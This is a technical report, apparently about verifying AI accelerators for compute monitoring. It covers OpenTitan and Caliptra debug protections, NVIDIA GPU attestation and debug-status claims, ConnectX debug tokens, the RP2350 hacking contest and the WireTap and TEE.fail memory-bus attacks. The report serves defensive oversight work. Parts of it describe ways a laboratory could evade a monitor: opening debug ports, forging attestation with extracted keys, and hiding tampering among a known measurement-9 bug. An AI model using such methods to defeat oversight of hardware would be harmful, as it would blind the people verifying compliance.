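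An OpenTitan chip on the same board as an accelerator would reveal even less about the accelerator. OpenTitan's lifecycle state covers only its own debug ports, and opening the accelerator's debug port would not change OpenTitan's keys.

### If the chip misreads its lifecycle value

Tying keys to the lifecycle state works only if the chip reads that state correctly at start-up. A brief electrical disturbance can corrupt the reading, and researchers have made the Raspberry Pi RP2350 microcontroller misread its fuse state.

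OpenTitan protects its lifecycle state in several ways. It stores the state as 20 words of 16 bits each, and any two states differ in at least two words. After the first reading, the chip reads the memory twice more, once forward and once in reverse, and compares the results. A reading of all zeros puts the chip in its blank state, where it does nothing useful without a secret token. Illegal patterns put it in the invalid state. Programming can only change 0s to 1s, so nobody can rewrite a repair state as a production state.

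If a fault still made a production chip read its state as repair, debugging would open, but the key manager should receive the same wrong value and derive the wrong identity. The more dangerous fault would open the debug port while the key manager still received the production value, leaving the chip with both production keys and an open port. OpenTitan makes this fault harder to cause by sending each control signal as four bits, with 0101 for on and 1010 for off. All four bits have to flip to change on to off or off to on, and any other combination is invalid.

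Caliptra's main block is less protected against bit errors, because its values for locked and unlocked debugging, 111 and 011, differ in only one bit. If an error changes the debug-locked bit from 1 to 0, Caliptra erases its secrets, which is inconvenient but safe. The opposite error is worse, because Caliptra could start with its production secret while debugging is open in the surrounding chip. CHIPS Alliance lists disturbance of this input as a threat, with environmental monitoring and protection as the defence. In version 2, OpenTitan's lifecycle controller sits upstream and adds redundancy, but the chip still has to translate the controller's output into the three-bit value.

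The specification is also inconsistent about undefined values. One definition treats every undefined state as insecure, which means erasing the secrets, but a note to the table of states treats the unused values as secure. The difference could determine what happens after a misread, so anyone assessing a finished chip should check which rule its circuits follow.

### If the laboratory obtains the device secret

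The key derivation does not protect against the case in the last row of the worked example, because a laboratory that has S can choose L itself. OpenTitan's full formula has more inputs, including the secret built into the circuits, but that secret is the same in every chip of a hardware revision.

The repair state might offer a way to S. Software cannot read the root key after the manufacturer has locked it. However, OpenTitan warns that its access signals for such secrets restrict software but not scan chains, which a malicious user might exploit. The repair state opens the scan chains and supplies the root key to the key manager. OpenTitan does not describe extracting the root key this way from a chip in repair, but a monitor would want the manufacturer to show that it is impossible. Otherwise, a laboratory could give up the chip's production state and compute its production keys elsewhere.

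An attacker could also read the fuses directly. Both designs encrypt the secret stored there with a key that is built into the circuits and shared by a whole class of chips, much like the Intel wrapping key that Ermolov extracted. CHIPS Alliance advises treating any such shared key as having little value, and none after a few quarters, because an attacker can learn it by destroying one chip.

CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra excludes attacks that open the package. CHIPS Alliance still requires fuse protection that forces an attacker to damage the chip to read the secret, and it argues that using a destroyed chip's identity would typically involve slipping a counterfeit into the supply chain. That is reasonable for a cloud company buying chips from a trusted factory. In the monitoring case, however, the laboratory already has the chip and controls its network connection, so it can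 use a destroyed accelerator's identity without a counterfeit.

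## NVIDIA accelerators: debug fuses, debug tokens and the reported debug status

NVIDIA's GPUs are the accelerators a monitor is most likely to encounter, but NVIDIA publishes much less about how they handle debugging than the designers of Caliptra and OpenTitan do about their own designs. A verifier that checks one of these GPUs outputs a debug status, but it probably infers that status rather than reading it from a flag in the GPU's signed report. NVIDIA's newer network adapters do report such flags, and a security chip on some of its boards counts debug tokens, but no public document describes either feature in a GPU.

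### How an H100 starts and signs its report

Confidential computing came to NVIDIA GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It joins the GPU to a protected virtual machine on the host processor and encrypts the data that passes between them. Most of the system is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on an H100 by modifying the open parts of the driver, intercepting messages to the GPU and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They describe the start-up as follows:

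1. On boards that have one, an external root of trust (a separate controller made by Microchip) checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's permanent start-up code checks it too.
2. The kernel driver on the host sends the FSP two firmware images for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU.
3. The FSP verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first image and lets it run. That image then loads and verifies the second.
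4. A further processor, SEC2, starts after the GSP.

The manufacturer burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then signs a certificate for the attestation key with the identity key. The certificate chain contains five certificates and ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.

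The report contains 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The VBIOS is the firmware in the GPU's flash memory. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the records.

Public sources disagree about which processor signs. NVIDIA's patents attribute attestation to SEC2, while a 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's conference, attributed it to the FSP. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. The difference would matter to a laboratory, however, because a debug port that reached only one of the processors might not expose the attestation key.

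The effect of debugging on the GPU's keys is also undocumented. Caliptra replaces its device secret when somebody enables debugging, so the certificate chain no longer leads back to the manufacturer. On an H100, different firmware should produce a different attestation key, but the GPU certifies that key itself. Unless debugging also blocks access to the GPU's identity key, the GPU could issue a valid certificate for the new attestation key. The signature would then pass, and a verifier would have to detect the different firmware from its measurements.

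Like the designers of Caliptra, Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package. They consider these difficult and very likely to ruin the chip.

### Production and debug fuses

NVIDIA's open kernel driver includes two versions of the GSP's first firmware image, one signed for production GPUs and one for debug GPUs. Before starting the GSP, the driver reads a fuse that shows whether debugging is disabled on that processor, then sends the matching version. NVIDIA therefore makes some GPUs whose fuses leave debugging enabled, presumably for its own engineers and close partners.

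A laboratory that owns the host can change the driver and send the other image. This should not turn a production GPU into a debug one, because the FSP checks the signature and should reject an image signed for the wrong kind of chip. The driver's source code does not show whether a debug token from NVIDIA can override the fuse, because closed firmware inside the GPU would control that.

The driver's reading of the fuse is of no use to a monitor, because the laboratory controls the driver. The GPU's signed report is a better source. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who had loaded a modified kernel driver was surprised that attestation still passed. According to the reply, NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware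 that the driver loads onto it.

So the report does cover the fuses. The reply does not specify which fuses, or which of the 64 records covers them. NVIDIA's reference files don't show this either, because they give each GPU measurement a generic name based on its index number. Users have asked for a list of what the indices mean, but NVIDIA has not published one.

It is also unclear whether the verifier has anything to compare the fuses with. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a common format for the results of checking a protected virtual machine together with its NVIDIA GPUs. The May 2026 draft includes a sample result for a GPU from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The sample sorts what the GPU reported into items that match a reference value, items that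 have no reference value, and items that contradict one. "GB100 Fuses" is listed among the items with no reference value, and the GPU still receives the overall status "affirming", which is a pass.

If real verifiers behave like this, somebody could change a Blackwell GPU's fuses without affecting the verdict. The sample is weak evidence that they do, because whoever wrote it seems to have assembled it by hand. Its GPU model field decodes to "GH100", a Hopper chip.

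A documented NVIDIA product does follow the same pattern. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* lists a hash of the fuses and straps (fixed electrical settings on the board) for one of the company's network adapters, and marks it as absent from the reference file. One possible innocent reason is that some fuses may hold values unique to each chip, so no single reference could match every chip of the model.

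A monitor could get around the problem by collecting a full report from every GPU before delivery, keeping all 64 records as its own references, and comparing later reports with them. Firmware updates would change some of the records, but a record that covered only fuses should stay the same for the life of the GPU. The comparison would therefore reveal an unlock that blew a fuse, but not one that used a temporary token and left the fuses unchanged.

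### DevTools mode

Confidential computing on these GPUs can be set to off, on, or DevTools. In DevTools mode, a program goes through the same steps as in production, but the security protections are off and performance counters are available so that developers can profile and debug. The mode is closer to a debug enclave on an Intel processor than to an open JTAG port. The owner can select it on an untouched GPU, so its use is not evidence that a laboratory has opened the chip.

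It still matters to a monitor, because the production setting activates a firewall that blocks most of the host's access to the GPU's control registers and memory. When confidential computing is off, an administrator of the host can read and change both over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the host, which provides much of what a debug port offers.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading an H100's entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in each setting. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still returned a value. NVIDIA has not explained what those locations do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to justify leaving them accessible. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show whether the host could change them.

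The setting can be changed. According to the same study, the GPU can store it in an attached memory chip, and a change takes effect at the next reset. An accelerator now in the production setting may therefore have been fully exposed to its host earlier.

A signed statement of the current setting would be useful to a verifier, but the public documents do not guarantee one. NVIDIA's list of the claims its verifiers produce for a GPU has no entry for DevTools mode. The draft by Kostal and colleagues comes closer, because it has a field for the purpose of an attestation that separates infrastructure checks from different forms of confidential computing, but it does not mention DevTools either. DevTools mode may well change one of the 64 measurements, which would make the comparison with the reference values fail, but NVIDIA has not documented which measurement would change.

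### Where the dbgstat value comes from

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines dbgstat in one line as showing whether the GPU's debug facilities are enabled or disabled. Those are the only two values. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has the same line for the chips that connect GPUs to one another.

NVIDIA states that its attestation results follow the EAT standard, which defines five values for dbgstat. The plain value "disabled" means only that debugging is disabled now. NVIDIA could report "disabled-since-boot" if its GPUs tracked whether debugging had been enabled since boot. NVIDIA's definition has only two values, which suggests that either the GPUs don't track this or the verifier doesn't pass the information on.

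The dbgstat claim also comes from a different party than the debug flags in earlier sections. The GPU signs its 64 measurements, and a separate program, the verifier, checks them and writes the list of claims, including dbgstat. The verifier may be NVIDIA's online service or a tool that runs inside the owner's virtual machine. A monitor should ignore claims from the owner's tool, since the owner could edit them. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* shows a safer arrangement, in which one command collects the GPU's signed evidence and another verifies it. The monitor can choose the nonce, let the owner collect the evidence, and run the verification command on its own computer.

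NVIDIA does not explain how the verifier sets dbgstat. The verifier might copy a debug bit that the GPU reports, or it might write "disabled" whenever all the measurements match, on the assumption that they would not match on a GPU with debugging open.

The public evidence favours the view that the verifier infers debug status from matching measurements instead of reading a debug bit in the report. When an H100 on Google Cloud failed attestation in 2026, one measurement did not match, but the GPU's signature and certificates were valid. The verifier returned null for both dbgstat and the secure boot claim. A debug bit in a correctly signed report would still have been readable, whereas a null would be expected if the verifier needs a full match before it can write "disabled".

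The draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff supports the same conclusion. For each component, it has one list of values copied from the component's own evidence and another of conclusions that the verifier added. The copied values include the debug attribute for an Intel trust domain, and separate entries for boot, kernel and hypervisor debugging for a virtual machine on Azure. For the GPU, the only copied values are the manufacturer and the model, and dbgstat appears in neither list. If the GPU's report contained a debug bit that NVIDIA's staff wanted verifiers to pass on, they would have had an obvious place to put it.

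Neither observation is conclusive. If the verifier stopped at the first mismatch, dbgstat would be empty even if the GPU had sent a bit, and the draft may omit a bit that exists. NVIDIA could resolve the question with a sentence of documentation.

If the verifier infers dbgstat from the measurement comparison, the claim adds nothing to the comparison's result, and the value "enabled" might never appear in practice. A GPU with open debugging would produce a null, as would a GPU with the wrong firmware or a harmless fault. "Disabled" would be reliable only if opening debugging always changes a measurement that has a reference value, and an outsider cannot check this because the GPU's measurement indices are undocumented.

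Sending the evidence to a second company does not get around this. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests a TDX virtual machine together with H100 or B200 GPUs, but it passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verifier and copies the resulting claims into its own token. The monitor then has two signatures on one opinion about the GPU. (The processor's half of such a token has a problem of its own, since researchers in 2025 forged evidence around genuine GPUs.)

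A policy also has to reject a null dbgstat. The example in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation tool does this because it accepts a GPU only if secure boot is true and dbgstat equals "disabled". A rule that instead rejected any GPU whose dbgstat equals "enabled" would not catch a null. The overall attestation result would still be false, but the policy would reject the GPU only if it also checked that result.

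### The measurement 9 mismatch on Google Cloud

The failed attestation of 2026 shows what a verifier sees when something is wrong with a GPU and nobody suspects tampering. The virtual machine passed attestation every time its owner started it from a full stop. After a reboot it failed with a mismatch at measurement 9, whether the reboot came from the user, Google's automatic system or host maintenance. Further reboots did not fix the problem, but fully stopping the machine and starting it again did.

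Google Cloud lists the fault as a known issue and recommends the same remedy. On 1 September 2026, Google and NVIDIA were still working on a fix, according to the notice. The person who reported the failure also called the null values for dbgstat and secure boot a known NVIDIA issue.

The most likely explanation is that a reboot restarts the virtual machine without fully resetting the GPU, and something left from the previous session alters the measurement. A full stop releases the GPU and clears it. This fits the pattern, but neither company has published a cause, and nobody outside NVIDIA can tell from the documents what measurement 9 covers. The tables for other NVIDIA products do not help, because index 9 is a firmware security version on the ConnectX-9 network adapter but a hash of another component's firmware on the company's board-level security chip.

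A verifier looking for tampering cannot infer from the null whether debugging was open or closed, and should treat the GPU as having failed to establish its debug status. The valid signature makes the mismatch more interesting because it shows that a GPU with a key certified by NVIDIA reported an unexpected value, whereas a forger who held that key would have sent the expected one.

The remedy is awkward for a monitor because a full power cycle would also end most debug sessions and clear any flag that lasts only until a reset. If the owner stops and restarts the machine and the next report passes, the pass is equally consistent with a software bug and with laboratory work that has since finished. The cloud provider may also assign a different GPU after a full stop. NVIDIA's claims include a unique identifier for each device, so the verifier can at least check whether the GPU that passed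 is the one that failed.

A laboratory that has opened a GPU can also blame a common harmless fault. Suppose that in one month 100 GPUs in a monitored fleet fail at measurement 9 because of the bug, and one more fails because somebody opened it. Each failure then has about a 1% chance of coming from the opened GPU, and every owner can cite Google's notice as an explanation. The monitor may not be able to afford to investigate all 101.

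The monitor can improve those odds by checking the reported value as well as the index. Claims from NVIDIA's older online verifier listed each mismatched index with its reported and expected values, and a monitor that holds the raw evidence can extract the same information. If the bug always produces the same wrong value on GPUs with the same firmware, a GPU that reports a different wrong value stands out. A monitor that had to tolerate the bug could then make an exception for only the value the bug produces. Ignoring measurement 9 would be much riskier, because that measurement might cover something that a debugger needs to change.

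NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives ordinary customers different advice for a related failure, in which the signature on a report does not verify. It lists corruption, tampering and a software bug as possible causes, and tells the user to request another report and to contact NVIDIA only if the problem persists. A customer who wants a working machine can reasonably discard the first report, but a monitor should keep it, as it should keep a rejected token from an Arm server.

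### Debug tokens on the ConnectX-9

NVIDIA's network adapters are much better documented. They also matter because traffic between accelerators passes through them, and a monitor might want to measure it. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* lists the measurements that the adapter reports over SPDM, with the index, size and meaning of each. Measurement 14 is the status of the adapter's debug tokens.

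The measurement is a 32-bit number that uses its lowest six bits, in pairs. Each pair covers one type of token: a runtime token for customer support, a token for debug firmware, and an "FRC" token, which the table does not explain. The lower bit of a pair shows whether somebody has applied that token since the last reset, and the upper bit shows whether it is in use now. Some example values decode as follows:

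| Value | Lowest six bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0x00 | 000000 | No token in use, and none applied since the last reset |
| 0x03 | 000011 | Customer-support token applied since the last reset and in use now |
| 0x04 | 000100 | Debug-firmware token applied since the last reset but no longer in use |
| 0x30 | 110000 | FRC token applied since the last reset and in use now |

The reference value is zero, so any token makes the comparison fail, even one that the adapter's owner used for an honest support call. The verifier can read the status directly because the adapter sends the bits unhashed and each bit has a published meaning.

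These bits cover the same periods as bits 1 and 3 of the SPDM device mode record, so a restart should clear them too. The table has no bit for a token applied before the last reset. It also does not list the device mode record, whose bit 4 would cover that case.

NVIDIA labels measurement 14 as firmware configuration, which suggests that firmware assembles it. Someone with a token to run debug firmware might then be able to influence the measurement. The adapter also reports hashes of its main firmware, which should differ from their reference values while debug firmware is running. A laboratory would therefore have to falsify several measurements consistently.

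A verifier must also check which version of the table applies. On the previous model, the ConnectX-8, NVIDIA added the token status in version 1.2.0 of the measurement format. In version 1.1.0 the same index was reserved, with every bit set to 1, so a verifier that applied the new meaning to an old report would conclude that all three tokens were in use. Accepting either version would be a more serious mistake, because a laboratory might install older firmware that does not report tokens. The format version is a measurement, at index 1, so the verifier can require 1.2.0 or later.

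Version 1.3.0 also added, for both adapters, the minimum security version of each piece of firmware, which appears to be the oldest version the adapter will still accept. A monitor could use it to check before delivery whether an adapter can go back to older firmware. NVIDIA publishes no reference value for it, so the monitor would have to choose its own.

Measurement 50, a 92-byte record called "debug token configuration", contains the adapter's unique identifier, its firmware version, the identifier of a key pair, a status byte and a 32-byte nonce. This looks like the information an engineer would send to NVIDIA when requesting a token. If so, each token works on only one adapter, and the nonce may limit it to one request. NVIDIA would then have a list of the tokens it had issued, and a monitor with access to that list could compare it with what the adapters reported. There is no mention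 of such a list in the measurement tables.

### A count of debug tokens, but not on a GPU

The closest thing to a permanent debug record in NVIDIA's public documents is on the external root of trust, or eRoT, the kind of board-level chip that checks a GPU's FSP firmware on some H100 boards. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* describes the 64 measurements that these chips return on a switch tray, the part of a rack that holds the chips connecting the GPUs. Measurement 51 has three parts:

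- a bit that shows whether a debug token "was installed"
- a bit that shows whether one is installed now
- a 32-bit count of debug token installations

A count is more informative than a flag. If an honest repair accounts for one installation and the chip reports two, the monitor knows there is another to explain. NVIDIA does not state in its table whether the count survives a reset, or whether the chip stores it in fuses or in memory that a laboratory could restore from a copy. The 32-bit size hints at a lasting record, since it would be an odd choice for a count that started again at every restart. A monitor should still ask NVIDIA before relying on the count.

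The token is also probably for the eRoT, not the chip it protects. The accompanying configuration record, at measurement 50, contains the eRoT's firmware version and a serial number, but nothing about the protected chip's firmware. The table lists four kinds of component that an eRoT on this tray can protect, none of them a GPU. Even on a GPU board with an eRoT, a count of zero might show only that nobody had debugged the eRoT.

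In the same document, NVIDIA advises verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. This avoids false alarms from serial numbers and build dates, but it also discards the debug token configuration and, on some other NVIDIA products, fuse hashes. A monitor should keep these measurements for later comparison, even if it leaves them out of its pass-or-fail decision.

NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* covers a chip that connects GPUs in the Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell. The chip has the same measurement 14 as the network adapters, with the same three tokens and the same reference value of zero. There is no equivalent public table for a Hopper, Blackwell or Rubin GPU. In a rack, the adapter, the connecting chip and the eRoT can each have a documented debug token status, but the GPU that does the training does not.

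This lack of documentation does not show that the GPUs lack such flags. An H100's report has 64 records, and one of them may already hold the status of its debug tokens. NVIDIA could describe the records to a monitor in confidence. Otherwise, the monitor could ask NVIDIA to unlock one GPU with a genuine token while the monitor is present, and collect four reports: before the unlock, while the debug port is open, after it closes, and after a full power cycle. Any record that changed in the second report would show that the GPU measures its debug state. If the records in the fourth report matched those in the first, the monitor would know that the GPU's reports keep no trace of a debug session after a full power cycle.

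## Raspberry Pi RP2350: debug access and fuse contents obtained from locked chips

A verifier that accepts a chip because its fuses disable debugging assumes that debugging will stay disabled and that nobody can extract the chip's secrets while it is. Raspberry Pi, a British company known for small, cheap computers, tested both assumptions publicly in 2024 by offering a prize for extracting a secret from a locked RP2350, a microcontroller (a small processor for use inside other products). Four independent entries succeeded. One enabled debugging that the chip's fuses had disabled, and another read the fuse memory physically, without debug access.

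### What the contest required

The RP2350 keeps its security settings and its secrets in the same one-time-programmable memory. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2024) lists the permanent changes that lock a chip for the contest:

- store a hash of the public key that the chip uses to check firmware signatures
- turn on secure boot, so that the chip runs only signed firmware
- disable debugging
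- turn on the glitch detectors, which look for interference with the chip's operation
- write a 128-bit secret and lock the part of the memory that holds it

The RP2350 has two Arm cores and two RISC-V cores, and Raspberry Pi designed most of its protections for the Arm cores. According to Embassy's *Struct Crit1*, part of the documentation for an open-source programming toolkit, the secure boot fuse also permanently disables the RISC-V cores.

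A contestant who reported a successful attack would receive a board with a new secret and have to extract that one too. The secret was 128 bits long, so a correct answer could not be a lucky guess.

The contest began in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and Raspberry Pi announced it publicly in *Can you hack our new chip*. Nobody won the initial $10,000 prize by the one-month deadline, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi announced the four winners in *Security through transparency* and paid each the full $20,000. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had commissioned to evaluate the chip, found a fifth weakness outside the contest. All five attacks need physical access to the chip.

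| Found by | What the attack achieved | Did it open debugging? | Fixed in the A4 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | The chip misread its fuses and started with the wrong settings | yes | yes |
| Marius Muench | The chip ran unsigned code | no | yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Unsigned firmware got past the signature check | no | yes |
| IOActive | Stored bits became readable in the silicon itself | no | no |
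| Hextree | A locked part of the fuse memory stayed readable | no | yes |

The researchers later described all five attacks in a peer-reviewed paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025). They report that they re-enabled disabled processor cores and debug ports on a locked chip.

### Misread fuses

The RP2350 copies its critical settings from fuses early in each start and then works from the copy. Cullen's *Hacking the RP2350*, presented in December 2024, describes disturbing the chip so that this copy was wrong. The fuses still held the right values, but the chip started with its Arm cores off, its RISC-V cores on and debugging allowed, which made the secret easy to read.

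Raspberry Pi had anticipated disturbances of this kind. As a check, the chip also reads a known value close to each critical setting, and this value should be wrong if something has disturbed the reading. In Cullen's attack, the chip misread the settings but still read the known values correctly, so the check passed.

The contest did not involve attestation, but the RP2350 can run software designed to provide it. TrustedFirmware-M's *RP2350* describes an open-source implementation of Arm's PSA adapted for this chip. Code that TrustedFirmware-M contributors have proposed sets the attestation token's lifecycle claim from a stored lifecycle value, not from the debug setting that Cullen changed. If that code had run during the attack and read the stored value correctly, the token would have shown a secured chip while the debug port was open. A hash of the fuses, like the one NVIDIA's network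 adapters report, would also have matched its reference value.

A report could be more accurate if it included the settings the chip is actually using. Embassy's *Struct rp_pac::otp::regs::Critical* describes a register on the RP2350 that holds the critical flags as the chip read them at start-up. Debugging was allowed during the attack, and that register should have shown this. A fresh reading of the fuses would have shown debugging as disabled, even if the fuses were read accurately.

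In practice, a verifier would probably have received neither report. The PSA software runs on the Arm cores, which were off, and whoever held the debugger controlled the code that did run. The verifier would have received either nothing or whatever the laboratory chose to send. After an undisturbed restart, the chip would read its fuses correctly and accurately report that it was secured, as it did before the attack.

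The first of the three conditions for a visible trace failed here because the chip had the wrong settings and did not detect the error. The second failed because there was no record to survive until the next report. The third would also fail on any chip that kept its device secret where the debugger could read it. Deriving keys from the lifecycle state would help only if the key derivation also received the wrong value.

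An inspector who examined the chip on site might still have found evidence. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) state in *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* that Cullen's attack and Courdesses's both needed irreversible changes to the chip, which could destroy it. Those changes would not appear in a report.

### Secrets extracted with the flags still correct

Muench, Courdesses and Hextree obtained the secret without opening the debug port. During their attacks, a report that debugging was disabled and secure boot enabled would have been accurate but useless to a verifier, because the flags describe the chip's configuration and the attacks made the chip briefly depart from it.

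In Courdesses's attack, the chip checked firmware with a valid signature and then ran different firmware. This suggests a way around firmware measurements, the usual defence against unauthorised code. If attestation software took its measurement from the same check, the report would contain the hash of the genuine firmware.

The glitch detectors could in principle leave better evidence if the chip kept a permanent count of how often they triggered. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) explains that a detector resets the chip when it triggers, but describes no such count. It also warns that the detectors cannot catch every attack. A count, like OpenTitan's counter of attempted lifecycle changes, could reveal failed attempts even if the final attack went undetected. A laboratory with several chips could get around this by practising on those it was prepared to lose.

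### Reading the fuse memory physically

Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) at IOActive, another security company, bypassed the chip's logic. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* describes how they read stored bits from the exposed silicon with an instrument engineers use to analyse chip failures. The chip was not running, so its debug port and software locks had no effect.

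The RP2350's memory uses antifuses, bits that start at 0 and change permanently to 1 when the chip programs them. The bits are in pairs, and IOActive's method shows only whether at least one bit of a pair is 1. Raspberry Pi therefore wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction. But a product may well store a key in one half of a memory page and leave the other half blank. Each pair then contains one bit of the key and one 0, so the method reveals the whole key.

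Many organisations could afford this attack. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) estimates that it takes one to two weeks of preparation on spare chips, then one to two days for each target. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but some universities rent one out for about $200 an hour. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that an older method, which images the bits one by one, would cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key.

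IOActive expects a small chance that the attempt will damage the chip, while Raspberry Pi's datasheet gives a "moderate chance" of destroying it without recovering the contents. A successful attempt also ruins the chip, because it removes the wiring the chip needs to run.

A chip in this condition sends no reports during the work or afterwards. An honest owner's records would show that the chip stopped reporting and never resumed. But if the fuses contained a usable device secret, a laboratory could forge the chip's reports without a gap. The first condition failed because the root of trust was not running. The more damaging failure was that of the third condition, which failed because the laboratory had the key. A permanent debug record would not help, because nobody used the debug port.

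IOActive considers the additional risk small for products with a separate secret in each device, and much larger for products that share a secret. This assessment is reasonable for a company protecting its firmware, because a key taken from one chip does not unlock others that have their own keys. It is less reassuring for a monitor, although the laboratory would have to destroy an accelerator for each identity it obtained.

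Antifuses had a reputation for resisting this kind of attack, and vendors described their state as virtually impossible to detect. Older laser-cut fuses, by contrast, can be read under an ordinary microscope, according to Zonenberg and colleagues.

In 1999, Oliver Kömmerling and Markus Kuhn warned in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* that an attacker could reconnect the fuse that some manufacturers blew to disable a smartcard's factory test mode. An accurate report from a card altered this way would have shown the test mode as open, because the fuse was connected again. Cullen's attack changed what the RP2350 read from its fuses without changing the fuses themselves.

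### The changes Raspberry Pi made

The A4 revision of July 2025 fixed four of the five weaknesses. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the company prevented the misreading by changing the circuits around the fuse memory, and dealt with three other attacks by changing the chip's permanent start-up code. Both changes are in the silicon, so a software update cannot add them to older chips. The company stopped making the original revision, A2, and withdrew its remaining stock from sale, but by then it had sold more than half a million boards with an RP2350. The revision appears on top of the package, where a remote verifier cannot see it, so a report to the verifier would need to include it.

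A4 does not prevent physical reading. Raspberry Pi instead recommends giving each device its own keys and storing every secret alongside its complement, in which each 0 becomes a 1 and each 1 a 0. Every pair of bits then contains exactly one 1, so IOActive's basic method gives the same reading for every pair. IOActive expects that a more elaborate version could still separate the two bits, but it had not tested one when it published the result. Raspberry Pi had no plans for a further revision in July 2025.

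The contest also led Raspberry Pi to lower its estimates of how well the glitch detectors work, how hard it is to cause several faults in one attack, and how much a laser attack costs. A second contest asks for a practical way to extract the key from the chip's hardened decryption code by observing the chip from outside. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reported no winner after almost six months, and the company then made the task easier by removing one of the defences.

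### How far the results apply to an accelerator

An RP2350 costs about a dollar and is made on a 40-nanometre process, much older than those used for current AI accelerators. The physical reading of the fuses depends more on this difference than the other results do. IOActive considers it highly likely that every product with the same family of Synopsys memory on the same process is vulnerable, and it expects the method to apply to antifuses more widely, but it had not tested other vendors' memory or other processes.

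Encryption may matter more than the manufacturing process. The fuses of a Caliptra or OpenTitan chip would yield only an encrypted secret. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend this kind of protection because a memory block is easy to recognise on a chip, while an encryption circuit is hard to find among millions of logic gates. Ermolov's work on Gemini Lake shows that the decryption key can still be obtained, so a laboratory could recover the secret by both reading the fuses and obtaining the key.

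The misreading is more likely to affect other chips, because many share the design choice that causes it. *Security Highlight* (2025), from the chip security testing company Keysight, describes the copying of fuse values at start-up as a common weak point. OpenTitan uses repeated readings and redundant encoding to make such errors harder to cause. The RP2350's defence was simpler and failed in a way its designers had not foreseen.

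A separate root of trust would change the outcome, though not always in the verifier's favour. On the RP2350, one misreading opened the debug port and also switched off the cores that would have run the attestation software. On an accelerator, the root of trust might read its own fuses correctly while the compute section misread its debug setting. If the two parts compared settings, the root of trust could detect the mismatch and stop signing reports. Otherwise, it would keep sending validly signed reports, on schedule, that debugging was closed.

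The four successful entries show that a few skilled people, some with modest budgets, could defeat a serious design within five months, but they don't give a failure rate that a monitor could apply to other chips. A well-funded laboratory would have more equipment, but it might face a harder target with less public documentation. An accelerator vendor could provide more direct evidence by running its own contest. To win, a contestant would have to open debugging on an accelerator, not just extract a secret, and return it in working order. The accelerator's next attestation report would also have to pass.

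## Memory-bus attacks of 2025: attestation keys taken from chips in production state

In the autumn of 2025, researchers copied the keys that Intel's attestation reports depend on from working servers without opening a debug port, changing a fuse or damaging the processor. A server processor keeps most of its data in memory modules on the motherboard, and it encrypts the contents of enclaves and protected virtual machines before sending them there. Three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, defeated that encryption with cheap hardware on the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory. The processors stayed in their production state throughout, so there was no debug session for a flag to record.

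### What each attack obtained

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000 to extract the key that signs SGX quotes. They could then pass off another computer as a genuine SGX machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes one use of the key. (TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a general term for a protected area such as an enclave.) The Secret Network blockchain gives a shared secret to computers that present a valid SGX quote. The researchers joined its test network with a forged quote and received the secret.

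The hardware for Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven, costs less than 50 euros, according to the university. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack works against both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on systems with DDR4 memory, and that it can corrupt protected data or replay old data. In its announcement, the university mentions the extraction of sensitive information but no attestation key. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that this kind of attack can reach the attestation key on Intel's systems because they keep it in main memory.

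*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers extracted an Intel server's provisioning certification key, the Intel-certified key to which verifiers trace a quote. They used it to certify their own attestation keys, then signed SGX and TDX reports with those keys. The server was fully patched and had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's checks with that status.

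| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 30 September 2025 | autumn 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
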